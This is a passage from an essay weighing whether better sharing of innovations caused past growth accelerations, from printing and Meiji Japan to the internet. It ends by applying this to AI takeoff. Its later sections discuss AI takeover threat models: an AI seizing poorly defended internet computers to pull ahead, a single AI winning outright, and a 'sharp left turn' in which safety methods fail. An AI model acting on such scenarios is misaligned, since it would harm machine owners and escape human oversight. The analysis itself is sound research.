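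The difference between the earlier and later periods makes it unlikely that subscribers simply lived in cities that were always going to grow. But Squicciarini and Voigtländer treat subscriptions as a sign that a city had an educated elite, not as the cause of its success. Such people could have learned about British machines sooner, but they could also have been better at running factories or inventing things. The test shows that advanced knowledge among a few people mattered more than basic schooling, but it doesn't show whether sharing innovations played a part.

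*Flow of Ideas*, by Cinnirella, Hornung and Koschnick, comes closer to isolating the effect of sharing. In the late eighteenth century, landowners, officials and merchants in German lands founded economic societies to collect and publish useful techniques. The study located about 3,300 members and found that regions with more members produced more patents and more exhibits at world's fairs a century later. Interested and capable people were probably more likely to join, so this result alone could reflect the members' own qualities. But regions whose members belonged to the same society also later patented similar kinds of technology. This is stronger evidence for the effect of sharing, because talent doesn't easily explain why two regions worked on the same things.

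The best evidence that open sharing can speed up invention comes from the mines of Cornwall, which used steam engines to pump out water. Until 1800, James Watt's patent allowed him and his partner Matthew Boulton to charge the mines for the fuel their engines saved, and they sued engineers who built rival designs. After the patent expired, the engines at first got no better, and poor maintenance made some worse. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report with each engine's design and the amount of water it raised per bushel of coal.

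*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari 2004) describes how engineers could then see whose engine was doing best and copy it, and how few of them took out patents. Average fuel efficiency roughly tripled in about thirty years, doubling about every 19 years, while English productivity as a whole was doubling every 140. The patent had expired a decade before the reports began, so its end can't be the whole explanation.

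Allen's theory could also explain part of this case. Cornwall had no coal and shipped it from Wales, so its mines had an unusually strong reason to save fuel. But that reason was just as strong before 1811, when the engines weren't improving. High fuel costs probably explain why the managers wanted better engines, and the reports help explain how they got them so quickly. However, the case covers only one kind of machine in one county, and physical limits eventually slowed the gains.

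Japan provides the clearest test of sharing separately from invention, because the technology already existed elsewhere. In the mid-nineteenth century, most technical books were in a few European languages. After 1868 the new Meiji government set out to translate them, which included creating Japanese words for things that had none. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2024) uses British patents to identify the industries with the most to gain from the new technology, then examines which countries began to export more from those industries.

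Countries shifted towards the industries with the most to learn from British patents only if their people could read technical works in their own language. In Japan the shift began only after the supply of such works had reached Germany's 1870 level. The Meiji government was also building railways, founding schools and hiring foreign engineers, and any of these could have raised exports in general. But they are less likely to have favoured those particular industries at that particular time. The study is good evidence that written knowledge was necessary for catching up, but not that it was enough without the other reforms.

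### Catching up and leading

All four cases come after 1770, when English productivity had probably been growing for more than 150 years. France and Japan were largely adopting methods that others had invented, and catching up in this way raises productivity without permanently raising its growth rate. Even good evidence that sharing helps followers is therefore only weak support for the claim that it set off growth in the first country to industrialise. Cornwall is the only case where sharing visibly sped up the creation of new technology at the frontier, and the machine it improved had already existed for a century.

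Hanson's acceleration, however, is in world output, which depends heavily on the countries that industrialized after Britain. Even after 1810, English productivity took about 140 years to double. World output did not start doubling every 15 years or so until the twentieth century, after industry had spread through much of Europe and North America and to Japan. Part of the difference is because output also grows with the number of workers and the amount of equipment. But the world's growth rate could not have risen so far if industrial techniques had stayed in Britain, and the evidence from France and Japan suggests that access to knowledge helped determine who could use them.

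Catching up cannot explain why the leading countries have kept improving for two centuries, far faster than England did before 1800. People must also have begun creating new techniques faster. Better sharing may be part of the reason, as it was in Cornwall. To show that it came before the growth, historians would need to measure how quickly new techniques spread between English farms and workshops in the decades before and after 1600. A clear rise before productivity began to grow would support Hanson's account. If the rise came only with the societies and journals, better sharing would be a result of growth that then helped sustain it.

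## Why writing, printing and the internet started no new era

Writing, the printing press and the internet each let people share what they knew far more easily, but none of them visibly started a new growth era. Their arrival is much easier to date than the spread of farming methods between English villages around 1600, the speed of which nobody has measured. If better sharing causes accelerations, the most obvious improvements in sharing ought to have caused some.

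Hanson accepts that writing, computing and electronic communication started no new era of growth, and that sex and language didn't either. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation*, he argues that such changes were probably necessary for later accelerations but not enough on their own.

### Which exceptions the record can show

Sex and language are weak examples, because there are almost no growth figures from before and after them. Hanson's series for brain size covers the last half billion years, and sex is about twice as old as that. For language, his foraging era contains only three population estimates. The population doubled three times between 750,000 BC and 10,000 BC. Language may have sped up growth a great deal, since all three doublings could have come in the last 40,000 years of that period, about one every 13,000 years, without changing the population at either end.

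Writing appeared a little over 5,000 years ago, within the seven millennia for which IEEE Spectrum gives the economy a fairly steady doubling time of 900 years. The early figures are too rough to rule out a modest rise in the growth rate, but a 60-fold rise would be obvious.

### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press for movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, printers were working in 205 European cities and the price of books had fallen by two thirds. Yet *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) reports that economists have found no evidence of the press's effects in data on national productivity or income, and looks for them in the growth of cities instead.

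Cities that had a printing press by 1500 grew by about 20 percentage points more between 1500 and 1600 than cities that didn't, though they had not grown significantly faster in the century before. Printers might still have picked cities with good prospects, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of the press. At first only a few men in Mainz knew the method, and they carried it outwards, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early, whatever their prospects. An estimate based only on this distance gives an advantage of 78 percentage points, but it is only just statistically significant, so the true effect could be much smaller. The effect disappeared when Dittmar replaced Mainz with Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg, as it should if distance from Mainz mattered because of the press.

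Even the high estimate could be true without any visible change in world growth. The early printing cities in this comparison had about 3.2 million people in 1500, when world population was 425 million according to Kremer's table. Another 78 percent would be 2.5 million people, or 0.6 percent of the world total. Many of those people would have existed anyway, because cities of the time had more deaths than births and grew by attracting migrants.

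For the sharing view, it matters more whether the press raised the growth rate of these cities or only their size. After allowing for differences such as location and initial population, Dittmar's estimates imply that printing cities were about 21 percent larger than similar cities after one century, 30 percent after two and 35 percent after three. If they had kept the growth advantage of the first century, the gaps would have been 21, 46 and 77 percent. Most of the gain came early, as would be expected if printing raised the cities' size but not their long-run growth rate. But presses also spread to other cities after 1500, which would have narrowed the gap even if printing had raised growth everywhere.

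Religious wars also limited the gains from printing. Printed pamphlets helped to spread the Reformation, and the wars that followed depopulated many German and Dutch cities. Printing made it cheaper to spread ideas of every kind, and some of them did more harm than good.

### Faster adoption without faster growth

It is hard to tell whether the telegraph helped speed up economic growth, because it spread in the second half of the nineteenth century, when world growth was already accelerating and railways and steamships were also moving goods and people faster.

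Much better data are available for the internet era. In the United States, output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous twelve years, but almost the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947. Growth was unusually strong in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, but was 2.4 percent over the year to that quarter. If growth accelerated as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, output per hour would double about every six months.

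New technologies have nevertheless been reaching countries sooner and sooner after their invention. Fink and colleagues estimate how long each technology took to arrive and how heavily developing economies use it compared with advanced ones.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Use in developing economies, relative to advanced ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 years | 72% |
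| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28% |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 years | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44% |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 2 years | 135% |

The last row exaggerates how fast recent technology spreads. A network from 2009 can't yet have a lag of 50 years, and the figures for 4G count people within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. Still, the trend towards faster adoption is real, and it is much older than the internet. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that adoption had been getting faster throughout the last two centuries. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito add that countries' levels of use have converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

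The model that Comin and Hobijn use shows how this could happen without a lasting rise in growth. A country's productivity *A* depends on how far it trails the world's best technology:

A = A₀·e^(g(t − D))

Here *D* is the adoption lag in years, *t* is time, *g* is the rate at which the best technology improves and A₀ is a constant. If *g* is 2 percent, cutting the lag from 50 years to 15 gives the country 35 extra years of progress and doubles its productivity. Once the lag stops shrinking, growth returns to 2 percent. Since the model takes *g* as given, it can't show whether faster adoption also leads to more invention. If faster adoption did lead to more invention, the effect was too small to speed up the world economy, which took longer to double after 2000 than it had before, partly because population growth slowed.

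### Preparation for a later step

Hanson suggests that some improvements in sharing only prepare for a later step. Printing could have been one of these, preparing for the networks of experts that he credits with bringing about industry. Meiji Japan gives some support for this, since its exports shifted towards the industries with most to learn from British patents only after technical books became available in Japanese. But printing was not enough by itself, since China had printed books centuries before Europe and did not industrialize first.

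This defence is hard to refute. No society has industrialised without writing, but none has done so without money or metal tools either, so this pattern doesn't show that writing caused industrialisation. For computing, the claim can't be checked until the final step has happened.

The copying thresholds in models of culture also don't explain why a large improvement would have no effect. Farming and industrial economies were already growing, so they were above the threshold, and better copying should have made them grow faster immediately. Hanson would need a second, higher threshold and a reason to expect one. His idea that scattered communities suddenly join into one network could provide that reason for farming. It is less useful for the internet, which arrived in a world already connected by trade, post and telephones.

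### Delayed effects

A new way of sharing innovations might also take a long time to speed up growth. Economists found no productivity gains from computers until the mid-1990s, and Dittmar compares this with the lack of evidence for gains from printing. English productivity probably began to grow around 1600, a century and a half after Gutenberg. That growth could be a delayed effect of the press or a coincidence.

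The cities Dittmar studied had their greatest advantage in the first century of printing, which is evidence against a long delay in printing's economic effects. But those gains were mostly in commerce, and printing may have taken longer to help farmers and craftsmen, who made up far more of the economy.

Hanson's standard for past transitions is that each took less than one doubling time of the earlier economy. Suppose roughly the same limit applies to the delay before an innovation takes effect. Before industry the limit was 900 years, so printing could have taken centuries to have its effect. Today it is about 15 years, and most rich countries have had the internet for at least twice that long. By this standard, the internet alone would already have triggered the next transition if it were going to, though it might still help prepare for one.

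### When access stops being the limit

Printing makes texts cheap, but readers still have to understand them and be able to use them. Merchants were well placed to do both. The *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, the first known printed mathematics textbook, was written for young men going into trade. Hundreds of similar books soon followed, with examples that taught readers to convert currencies and divide profits. In 1494 Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping. Merchants could learn these methods from books, and the cities that gained most from an early press were ports. The gain for inland cities was small and statistically insignificant.

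Industrial skills didn't spread so well through text, and usually spread when skilled workers moved. Printing itself spread this way. The earliest known published instructions for casting type date from 1540, about ninety years after the first press. Printers could have published their methods, but they had a good commercial reason not to.

What people printed also mattered, and counts of presses or books don't measure it. Dittmar and Seabold found that cities grew more where printers produced more material on business education, and that competition between printers affected what they published.

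The adoption figures show a similar gap between access and use. The internet reached countries within six years on average, but developing economies still use it less than half as intensively as advanced ones. Fink and colleagues note that users may need new skills, supporting infrastructure and different ways of running a business before they benefit from a technology. Faster communication doesn't provide these by itself.

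This explanation has the best evidence, and sharing remains central to it, but a better way of sharing matters only if it eases whatever is limiting the spread of innovations at the time. The explanation also partly supports Yudkowsky's view, because if the limit is understanding, a mind that learns faster could do more for growth than a better way of sending it information.

### Harder discoveries

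The internet might have made researchers more effective while the remaining discoveries became harder to make, leaving growth unchanged. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured research productivity in the United States by dividing productivity growth by research effort. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

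Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity follows from how Bloom and colleagues measure it. If research grows 23-fold and growth stays the same, research productivity must fall 23-fold, whether ideas have become harder to find or firms spend money on research that adds little. They mention that established firms may be doing more research to defend their position in the market. They also cite evidence that inventors now file their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams, which suggests that people have to learn more before they can add anything new.

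The timing slightly supports the idea that better sharing helped. Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s. It fell almost fivefold in the first two decades, before computers became common, but only by a factor of 1.7 in the next two. However, the earlier period also includes a general slowdown in productivity growth that may have had nothing to do with ideas.

The kind of model that Bloom and colleagues think fits their evidence has a more awkward implication for Hanson:

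growth rate of A = k·S / A^β

*S* is research effort, *k* is how productive researchers would be if discoveries didn't get harder, and β measures how quickly they get harder. When growth is steady, productivity grows at the growth rate of *S* divided by β, which doesn't depend on *k*. If better sharing permanently doubles *k*, productivity growth doubles at first, then falls back as researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner. With β estimated at 3.4, productivity ends up about 23 percent higher than it would have been. Even a 60-fold rise in *k* would multiply productivity only by about 3.3 in the long run.

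American productivity grew quickly between 1996 and 2004 and then more slowly, and the economist Robert Gordon calls the burst temporary. A moderate improvement in sharing would produce roughly this pattern in the model. But if the same equation held in the past, no single improvement in sharing could have started a lasting era either, unless it also made the number of people contributing ideas grow faster. This defence of the sharing view therefore explains why the internet started no new era, but undermines the view's explanation for farming and industry.

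Newer evidence casts doubt on the premise. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed patenting across all American firms for 45 years. Patents per unit of research rose, and firms whose patents grew faster still had faster productivity growth. The growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since a firm can split one invention into several patents. But if the result holds, the cause of the slowdown lies somewhere after invention. Some of the missing growth may once have come from adopting other firms' ideas, in which case sharing between firms has become less effective despite the internet.

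### Choosing the winners in advance

Each of these defences could be right in some cases, but together they let a supporter of the sharing view explain any outcome. If growth rises after an improvement in sharing, the supporter can credit the improvement. If growth doesn't rise, the supporter can say that the improvement was preparation, that its effect is still to come, or that something cancelled it. Yudkowsky's ranking of innovations has the same weakness when he judges an innovation's rank by its effects.

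A version that could fail would have to measure improvements in sharing without looking at growth. At least three quantities matter:

- **Cost** is everything it takes to pass on an innovation, including the time the recipient spends learning it.
- **Fidelity** is how much of the innovation still works when it arrives.
- **Reach** is how many people who could use it are able to get it.

Printing cut the cost of a text by two thirds and greatly extended its reach. It conveyed arithmetic with excellent fidelity but metalworking poorly. Improved seed would also carry an innovation with high fidelity. But Hanson also has to explain why networks of scholars writing in Latin changed the growth rate when the press, which reached many more people, did not. Perhaps the scholars understood far more of what they received, but someone would have to measure that difference in fidelity.

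The theory would also have to include a rule for combining these quantities. A simple rule is to add up the delays in an innovation's spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm takes one year to hear of a new method, six to learn it and eight to build the equipment. Instant communication would cut the total from 15 years to 14, while halving the learning and building times would cut it to eight. Under this rule, the internet should have had a small effect, and a researcher could have predicted that in 1990 by timing the stages.

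Finally, the theory has to predict how much growth a given improvement should produce, and how soon. Adoption lags have fallen from 50 years to 15. If the rate of meetings had risen by the same factor, growth should have more than tripled in the basic model of growth through meetings and risen by about 80 percent in Luttmer's version. World growth rose by neither amount, so either adoption lags are a bad measure of the rate of meetings or the models leave out something important.

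Four accelerations are too few to test a rule with three quantities, because some version of it will fit them whatever happened. Smaller cases are more promising, especially where a new means of sharing reached some places before others for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects, as printing did around Mainz. A supporter of the sharing view could state in advance how much faster the early places should grow and for how long. If their lead kept widening at the predicted rate, that would be good evidence for the view. If their lead levelled off before the other places had equally good means of sharing, the improvement would have raised the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

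## What the argument implies about a sudden jump

The idea of a sudden jump, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about, combines at least four claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

| Claim | What would happen | If better sharing causes accelerations |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | Output or ability rises enormously at once | Unlikely, because innovations take time to spread and accumulate |
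| Jump in the world's growth rate | The world economy starts doubling far more often | Possible, and Hanson expects it |
| Single trigger | One innovation sets off the change | Possible, and Hanson expects it |
| One group far ahead | Whoever has the innovation first outgrows everyone else | Unlikely, because others soon copy it or trade for its benefits |

According to *Outside View of Singularity*, the next transition would "change the growth rate rather than capabilities directly". Better sharing could still cause a limited jump in capabilities as firms caught up with the best existing methods.

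Hanson's claim about a single trigger has less support than the other claim he accepts. He writes in IEEE Spectrum that one innovation led to agriculture and another to industry. But farming began separately at least seven times, and English productivity growth rose twice, so it isn't clear that one final step set off either change. Several changes could also raise the growth rate together, so a forecast of much faster growth doesn't depend on a single trigger.

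### What first movers gained in the past

Hanson's case against one group pulling far ahead starts with the gains of earlier first movers. In *History of Transition Inequality*, a blog post from 2008, he argues that these gains have shrunk with each transition:

- **Humans.** Everyone alive today descends from groups that at times numbered a few thousand people at most. Later waves of migrants from Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones.
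- **Farming.** In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers contributed about 20 to 50 percent of the later population. The locals supplied the rest because they learned the new techniques fast enough to survive.
- **Industry.** Western Europe had about 18 percent of the world's population in 1500. Hanson doubts that more than half of people today descend from those Europeans, so he puts their relative gain at less than 2.5 times.

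The last figure is slightly off, since half is about 2.8 times 18 percent. The farming figure has a more serious problem. European foragers supplied only 10 to 15 percent of modern Europeans' ancestry, but the figure implies 50 to 80 percent. Some of the remaining ancestry came from later steppe herders rather than the first farmers. Still, in Europe at least, most local foragers did not learn to farm in time to keep their share of the population.

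The farming figure is also the newcomers' final share of the population, while the industry figure is how many times a group's share grew. If farmers began as 1 percent of a region's people and ended as 30 percent, their share grew 30-fold, far more than Western Europe's 2.8-fold.

Counting descendants also leaves out power, as a reader objected in a comment on the post. Britain had about 1 percent of the world's people in 1750, and at its height the British Empire ruled roughly a quarter of the world's population. Industry was only one of the causes, because the conquest of India began before Britain industrialised. Hanson notes that Western Europe gained more in output than in descendants.

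The general order probably still holds after these corrections. Chimpanzees gained nothing from human culture, some foragers became farmers, and Japan became rich with techniques from abroad. But the decline is less steady than in Hanson's figures, and the first industrial countries dominated many others for a time.

### Why the advantage might have shrunk

*Outside View of Singularity* gives three possible reasons for the decline. One is that first movers had fewer and fewer generations in which to displace everyone else. A family line displaces others by having more surviving children, which takes many generations. Hanson supposes that rivals catch up after some fixed fraction of the time the economy takes to double. With 25-year generations, that doubling time was about 10,000 generations for foragers, 36 for farmers and less than one in the industrial era.

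He admits that this reason depends on how long a generation lasts. With enough computers, a company can copy an AI system in minutes, so thousands of generations would fit into a month. For AI, the argument could therefore favour the first mover.

Another reason is better sharing, which lets groups copy a new idea from one another. Without it, the idea spreads mainly because the group that has it displaces the others.

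Hanson also thinks groups that depend on each other find it harder to displace each other. Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, with which it was closely connected, while Western Europe gained much more relative to outsiders. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016) applies this to AI, reporting his view that a single AI could win outright only if it could reach its goals without trading or cooperating with anyone in any field. He thinks growth rates could plausibly rise massively in the near future, but that a single superintelligent AI is very unlikely to cause this.

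### Leads and doubling times

Much of this argument depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Suppose one group starts growing at a new, faster pace while the rest of the world barely grows. If *L* is the length of its lead and *D* is its doubling time, its size relative to the others rises by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

| Doubling time | Gain from a six-month lead | Gain from a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
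| 15 years | 2% | 10% |
| 3 months | 4 times | 256 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | about 17 million times |

A lead that hardly matters today could be decisive in an economy that doubles every month, as long as the leading group could get enough energy, materials and machines. The group's starting size matters much less, because a company with a thousandth of world output would need only ten doublings to match the rest of the world.

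A jump in the growth rate therefore makes it easier for one group to pull far ahead, unless others also copy much faster. The average adoption lag for recent technologies is 15 years, about as long as the world economy takes to double, so by the formula a lead of that length gives a twofold advantage. If the economy doubled monthly, the lag would have to fall to about a month to keep the advantage that small.

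The sharing view gives some reason to expect new methods to spread quickly if the next era begins with a better way of sharing that everyone can use. If growth accelerates for another reason, such as a supply of cheap emulated workers, new methods might still take years to spread. Hanson's reassurance about inequality would then be much weaker, although his forecast of faster growth could still be right.

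### The UberTool thought experiment

In posts from November 2008, collected in his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson describes an imaginary company called UberTool. Tools often help people improve other tools, sometimes in a circle, where one tool helps improve a second, the second a third, and the third the first. UberTool finds a set of tools with unusually strong links of this kind. It keeps nearly all its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

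Hanson asks what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. He says bursts of mutual improvement happen but usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the world's growth rate.

In Hanson's opinion, the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying the plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed the public a computer mouse for the first time, and also demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. Few people had understood so early what computers would make possible. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Their tools don't seem to have made them radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

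Hanson doubts that looking at modern software would have helped them much. Most tools become effective through thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and a small team can't supply them all, however good its main idea.

Engelbart's failure is good evidence that understanding a technology early is not enough to dominate an economy. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Engelbart's tools did not add researchers to his team. An AI that can do research could supply some of the small insights itself, although it would still need to test them in use.

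The two men largely agreed about what lets a winner pull ahead. Hanson's list of factors included early wins that bring more resources, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Winners gain less when competitors buy from each other, follow shared standards or learn about each other's work. He attributed the smaller advantages in farming and industry mainly to leaks of information. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the addition, and saw no reason why AI systems should build on their wins more than human teams do.

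### Whether an AI's advances would leak

Yudkowsky argues that an AI's advances need not spread across borders the way human advances do. People change jobs, and competitors can buy a machine and take it apart. A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* similarly argued that rivals would find it extremely difficult to reverse-engineer an AI whose code stayed on its owner's server.

In 2008, Yudkowsky thought that even if knowledge leaked, AI systems with different designs would have trouble using what others had learned. At the time, researchers could download databases of chess games, but not ready-made understanding to plug into any new program. Developers now publish trained models, so sharing what AI systems learn has turned out to be easier than he expected.

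He also doubted that many specialised AIs would trade skills in a market. An economy that can make toasters can also make light bulbs, because the same industries supply both. Similarly, he expected research in a field such as biology to draw on so many general abilities that an AI able to do it could learn other jobs. If so, a single AI would have less need to trade with others.

Yudkowsky also expects a large lead because of computing power. Many projects can use the same design at once but not the same computers, so an AI that took over poorly defended machines on the internet could keep rivals off them. He compares the fivefold growth of human ancestors' brains over about five million years with an AI's move onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. The extra hardware could push a slowly improving system past the threshold for a chain reaction of improvements.

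This scenario is more plausible for a small project than for today's leading ones. The leading projects already use some of the world's largest computing clusters, so they couldn't suddenly find 5,000 times as much capacity. A better way of using the same hardware could still give one of them a large advantage.

Yudkowsky later listed ways humanity wastes its combined brainpower. Scientists communicate slowly, in words, and often repeat one another's mental work. They also spend years learning what other people already know, and many never work on the most important problems. He suspects that humanity applies so little brainpower to any one problem that a fairly well-funded AI project could buy as much computing power. In a late 2021 conversation with Ngo, he added that human brains "don't scale and mesh", while developers could plausibly run more and more of an AI as one system, which he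 described as "communication between humans, but squared".

Most of these losses are failures of sharing, so the argument fits the sharing view surprisingly well. If better sharing caused past accelerations, a huge improvement in sharing inside one AI system could cause another acceleration. If outsiders learned from that system no faster than before, its owner could pull far ahead. So the sharing view is a reason to doubt that one group would dominate only if sharing also improves between groups.

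Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that it was then hard to improve a neural network's answers by giving it more computing power while it ran. Yudkowsky expected new designs to remove this limit. Developers have since used extra computing power to improve answers, by letting models work on a problem for longer and by running many copies at once.

Yudkowsky also thought in 2008 that programmers were fairly unlikely to push AI smoothly up to average human ability while the AI itself could not handle its own redesign. He said that this outcome would count somewhat against his view. AI has since developed much more like this than he expected, with several companies at similar levels. He also thought that an AI which went on to pass very clever people would understand its own workings and then improve explosively. The smooth rise so far doesn't settle whether he was right about that.

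### Whether the human jump could happen again

Early humans are the clearest case of one group leaving its rivals behind, so many people cite them as a warning about AI. Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly become much broader and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human history is no evidence that this will happen.

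Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, attributes the human jump to cultural transmission. In his account, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes reach the next generation. Culture let humans keep some of what each generation had learned. He estimates that a brain making two small adjustments a second would make about 1.2 billion of them in a 20-year generation. If only one in 10,000 were passed on, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as natural selection.

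That number is hard to take literally, because it equates half a second of learning in one brain with a generation of natural selection across a whole species. It also fits poorly with the population record, in which the number of foragers with culture still took about 250,000 years to double. But the argument depends only on a large gap between what animals learn and what they pass on.

Pope sees no comparable gap in AI. Developers put most of their computing power into a single large model, rather than running billions of steps of training, throwing away the result and then making one small change to the design. They usually train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the last. If the increase is tenfold each time, for example, all the earlier models together used only about 11 percent as much as the newest one, so recovering everything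 they had learned would help only a little.

He still thinks that AI could improve very quickly in two other ways. AI systems could contribute to AI research, which would speed up sharply once they contributed more than people do. Or they could seek out new training data, for example by running and analysing their own biology experiments. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and easier to study in advance.

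Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He thinks Pope's two routes closely resemble what humans did. He compares AI systems that improve AI training to people working out how to teach others, and systems that gather useful data to parents preparing lessons for their children. If an AI matched a human researcher but worked much faster and in many copies, Mowshowitz sees no reason why progress couldn't speed up by several orders of magnitude.

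He also argues that the human case is some evidence for sudden jumps in AI. If human abilities had risen steadily for millions of years, people would surely have been less worried about such jumps, so the jump that did happen should make them somewhat more worried.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit questions Pope's account of the past. Animals already had ways to pass on what they learned, such as imitation and teaching. If better transmission was so valuable, it is strange that natural selection did not improve these methods much sooner. Kulveit suggests that the decisive change may have been culture itself, as a new search process running across many brains. That search then led to discoveries such as fire, symbolic language and trade. Early humans may have needed a particular discovery more than a greater capacity to learn from each other. A search that depends on one crucial discovery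 is more likely to produce a sudden jump, and nobody knows whether AI research contains a similar discovery.

An event supports a theory only if the theory makes the event more likely. If Pope's explanation is right, humans would have made their jump whether or not learning systems generally tend to jump, so the human jump isn't evidence about whether AI will make one. But suppose, with invented numbers, that his explanation has a 60 percent chance of being right. If it is wrong, the human jump was certain if learning systems tend to jump, and had a 25 percent chance if they don't. The human jump was then certain with such a tendency and had a 70 percent chance without it (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25). Someone who began with even odds on the tendency should raise its probability from 50 to about 59 percent.

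With these numbers, the human case deserves some weight but not much. Pope gives good reasons why AI training differs from natural selection, but the evidence on apes and early humans doesn't clearly show that cultural transmission was the whole cause.

Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss another difference, which fits Hanson's emphasis on trade. Ngo argues that people will do whatever AI systems can't yet do, which should smooth out AI's effects. Early humans had no such help, and he thinks they would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had taught them its culture. Yudkowsky partly agrees, so he expects AI to have little effect on output until it can bypass the human economy altogether. He also thinks complicated systems often contain thresholds, so the history of AI will probably include some strange ones. Ngo's argument is persuasive while AI systems need people, but it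 gives no reason to expect smooth progress after that.

### How rare sudden jumps are in technology

There are far more individual technologies to study than growth eras. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, examined 38 trends, such as the size of ships. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier pace. It counted a jump as substantial if it was worth at least ten years of progress and as large if it was worth at least a hundred.

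| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a substantial jump | 20 |
| Trends with a large jump | 15 |
| Separate events behind the substantial jumps | 63 |
| Events that clearly caused a large jump | 10 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also reports the ten clear cases, which show that a technology can advance by more than a century's worth of progress at once. The figure of 15 out of 38 is not a reliable estimate of how many technologies do so, because the researchers mostly chose areas where they already suspected a jump. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

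These are all jumps in the level of one measure. A much larger ship doesn't make the world economy grow faster, and it need not give its owner power over everyone else. Nuclear weapons came closest to giving a country that power. They were far more powerful for their weight than any earlier explosive, and for four years only the United States had them, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb it had built with the help of spies. The monopoly gave the United States a large advantage, but not control of the world.

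So the technology record makes a sudden advance in some AI ability plausible, but it provides little evidence about whether that advance would raise the world's growth rate, because none of these trends measures growth in the whole economy. If AI systems are like the tractors and economies in Hanson's argument, a breakthrough in one part may also do little for the whole, unless that part had been holding back the rest.

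### How much three or four cases can support

Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10 percent. The historical record can't settle a disagreement like this, because the answer depends heavily on which cases one counts.

A simple rule for small samples, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If life, humans, farming and industry are the relevant cases, the first movers displaced nearly all their rivals in two out of four, so the rule gives a 50 percent chance of the same outcome next time. If only farming and industry count, it happened in neither case and the chance is 25 percent. Hanson's estimate should be lower than either because it covers one particular kind of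 AI takeover, but history alone doesn't justify an estimate below 1 percent.

The downward trend in first-mover gains is also weak evidence. Four unrelated numbers will be in descending order by chance one time in 24, and three will be one time in six. Even those odds are too favourable to Hanson, because he chose the cases and used different measures for them.

Yudkowsky calls arguments over which past events to compare "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. His example is someone who dismisses the idea of an intelligence explosion because past predictions of a new world have always failed. Hanson replied to the post that his own case had never rested only on projecting from the last three jumps. This is fair, since his low estimate relies mainly on the economics of innovation, especially his belief that minds, like economies, improve through many small changes.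 In 2008 he even gave a 25–50% chance that the series of growth eras would not continue roughly as before.

A few cases can still show what is possible. The Industrial Revolution shows that the world's growth rate can rise enormously without one country keeping the gains, and the arrival of humans shows that one group can leave its rivals behind when they can neither copy it nor trade with it. A better way to judge which case AI will resemble more is to compare how quickly rival developers copy each other's advances with how quickly the leading systems improve.

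## AI as a new way to share innovations

In 2022, Hanson included the direct transfer of brain states among his guesses at the next great improvement in sharing. Developers already do something like this with AI. Most AI systems today are neural networks, which store what they have learned in their weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network affect one another. A developer who copies the file of weights to another computer gets a second system with all the skills of the first, whereas a surgeon has to spend years training each new surgeon.

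### Four ways to pass on what a model knows

| Route | What the receiver gets | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Everything the model has learned | Anyone with the file and enough computers | Adds no new knowledge |
| Pooling weight changes | What many copies learned from different data | Copies of the same model | Fails if the copies have drifted too far apart |
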